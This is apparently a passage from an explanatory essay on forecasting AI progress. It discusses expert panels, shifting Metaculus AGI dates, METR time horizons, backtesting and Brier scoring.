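At 75% of the scenario's pace, the calculation gives mid-2027, and at 60% it gives early 2028. It assumes that progress will continue at the same fraction of the scenario's pace, and that revenue, compute and test scores show how close AI is to replacing programmers. A company could match the scenario on all three measures while its models still failed at some essential part of the job.

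### Asking a panel

When no trend exists for a question, forecasters can ask many people and combine their answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute questions repeatedly. Its members include AI experts, superforecasters and the public, and they give reasons as well as probabilities. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set of mathematical problems. Most of the panel's forecasts were far more cautious than the warnings of AI company leaders.

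Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation in the forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts. If one expert expects an event in 2035 and another in 2045, each with a standard deviation of five years, their combined forecast has a standard deviation of about seven years. Quoting only the panel's median leaves out both kinds of uncertainty, and adopting one expert's range leaves out the disagreement.

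In June 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave 2050 as the experts' median year for AGI and 2047 as the superforecasters'. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the panel gave a median probability of 80%. Taken at face value, the experts' figures imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), so the year by which they think AGI is more likely than not must be later.

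The definition requires AGI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. A single occupation where AI lags could therefore delay AGI for years, and a system that transformed most of the economy could still fall short. Physical work such as plumbing or building doesn't count, so a system could meet the definition without being able to do any of it.

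The panel has been too cautious about at least one near-term result. It forecast a score of 14% for 2026 on a coding benchmark where a model has already scored 33%. The institute thinks recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert expects much slower progress than is occurring. That is some reason to expect AGI earlier than 2050, but we can't convert an error in forecasting a coding score into a number of years, and the benchmark may have little to do with the occupations that will be hardest for AI.

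Wording can also distort a panel's results. One question put to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and gave panellists no way to reject all three. It asked them to predict how the panel would later judge events, but the institute reported their answers as the likelihood of each scenario. Critics pointed out the error, and *Introducing LEAP* now carries a corrected version.

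METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a more targeted use of a panel. METR and the institute gave eight experts and ten superforecasters several hypothetical test results and asked how much AI progress would accelerate if each one came true. This separates disagreement about what AI will be able to do from disagreement about what would follow, which a question about dates combines.

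### Dates that move

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can post and revise predictions, change with the news. 80,000 Hours reports that the date for strong AGI moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 about a year later. In late July 2026, Metaculus listed October 2032 for the first general AI system, which appears to be the same question, and August 2028 for a "weakly general" system, which has easier criteria. The choice of definition therefore changed the date by about four years, more than the shift of just over two years that 80,000 Hours reports.

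80,000 Hours attributes the later dates partly to disappointment with reasoning models. Many people had hoped that training on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, would also make models better at messier jobs such as organising an event. That mostly didn't happen in 2025. Much of the improvement came from using more computing time per answer, which companies can't keep multiplying without far more chips.

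Forecasts should change when new evidence arrives. But in 2025, scores on Epoch's index kept rising at a steady pace while opinion swung from excitement to gloom, so some of the change in forecasts may have reflected mood. Someone making a ten-year plan shouldn't rebuild it every time the forecast date moves by a year.

### Testing a method on the past

Forecasters can learn whether a method works without waiting years by backtesting it. They use only the data available at some earlier date to predict what came next, then compare the prediction with what happened.

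METR's time horizons show how easily a test of a forecasting method can go wrong. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a horizon of about four minutes. Doubling every 197 days would have taken the horizon to less than three hours by February 2026, compared with METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Doubling every 131 days gives 18 hours. But METR calculated the 131 days from models released in those same years, so the closer match isn't evidence that the method can predict. The 197-day figure also relies on some of that data. A fair test would use a doubling time calculated only from models available in March 2023, and there were very few of them.

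ADeLe's tests on new benchmarks partly avoid this problem, because the program had to predict results on questions that were not in its training data. However, the tests cover only models that already existed.

Probabilities need a scoring rule. A common one, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

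Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Forecasts can be graded by their Brier score, the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. On the Mathematical Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% scores 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One such miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because about one in 43 events given a 2.3% chance should happen even if the forecaster is good. But in the same tournament, the superforecasters also expected spending on AI training to grow much more slowly than it has so far. Repeated errors in one direction suggest a bias that a forecaster can correct.

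Backtests also help find the weak part of a model. For example, checking Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress against tasks other than image classification might have exposed the error that most distorted her forecast. A backtest should also compare the model with a simple rule, such as "next year's growth will equal this year's". If an elaborate model can't beat the simple rule on past data, its extra detail is no reason to trust it more.

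Forecasts of physical work are harder to backtest because a robot's results depend on its hands and the room as well as its program, and all three change from year to year. If this year's robot folds twice as many shirts as last year's, the cause may be a better gripper or a tidier table. A forecast that extends this trend covers the program, hands and room together, so it may fail when the robot moves to a different house.
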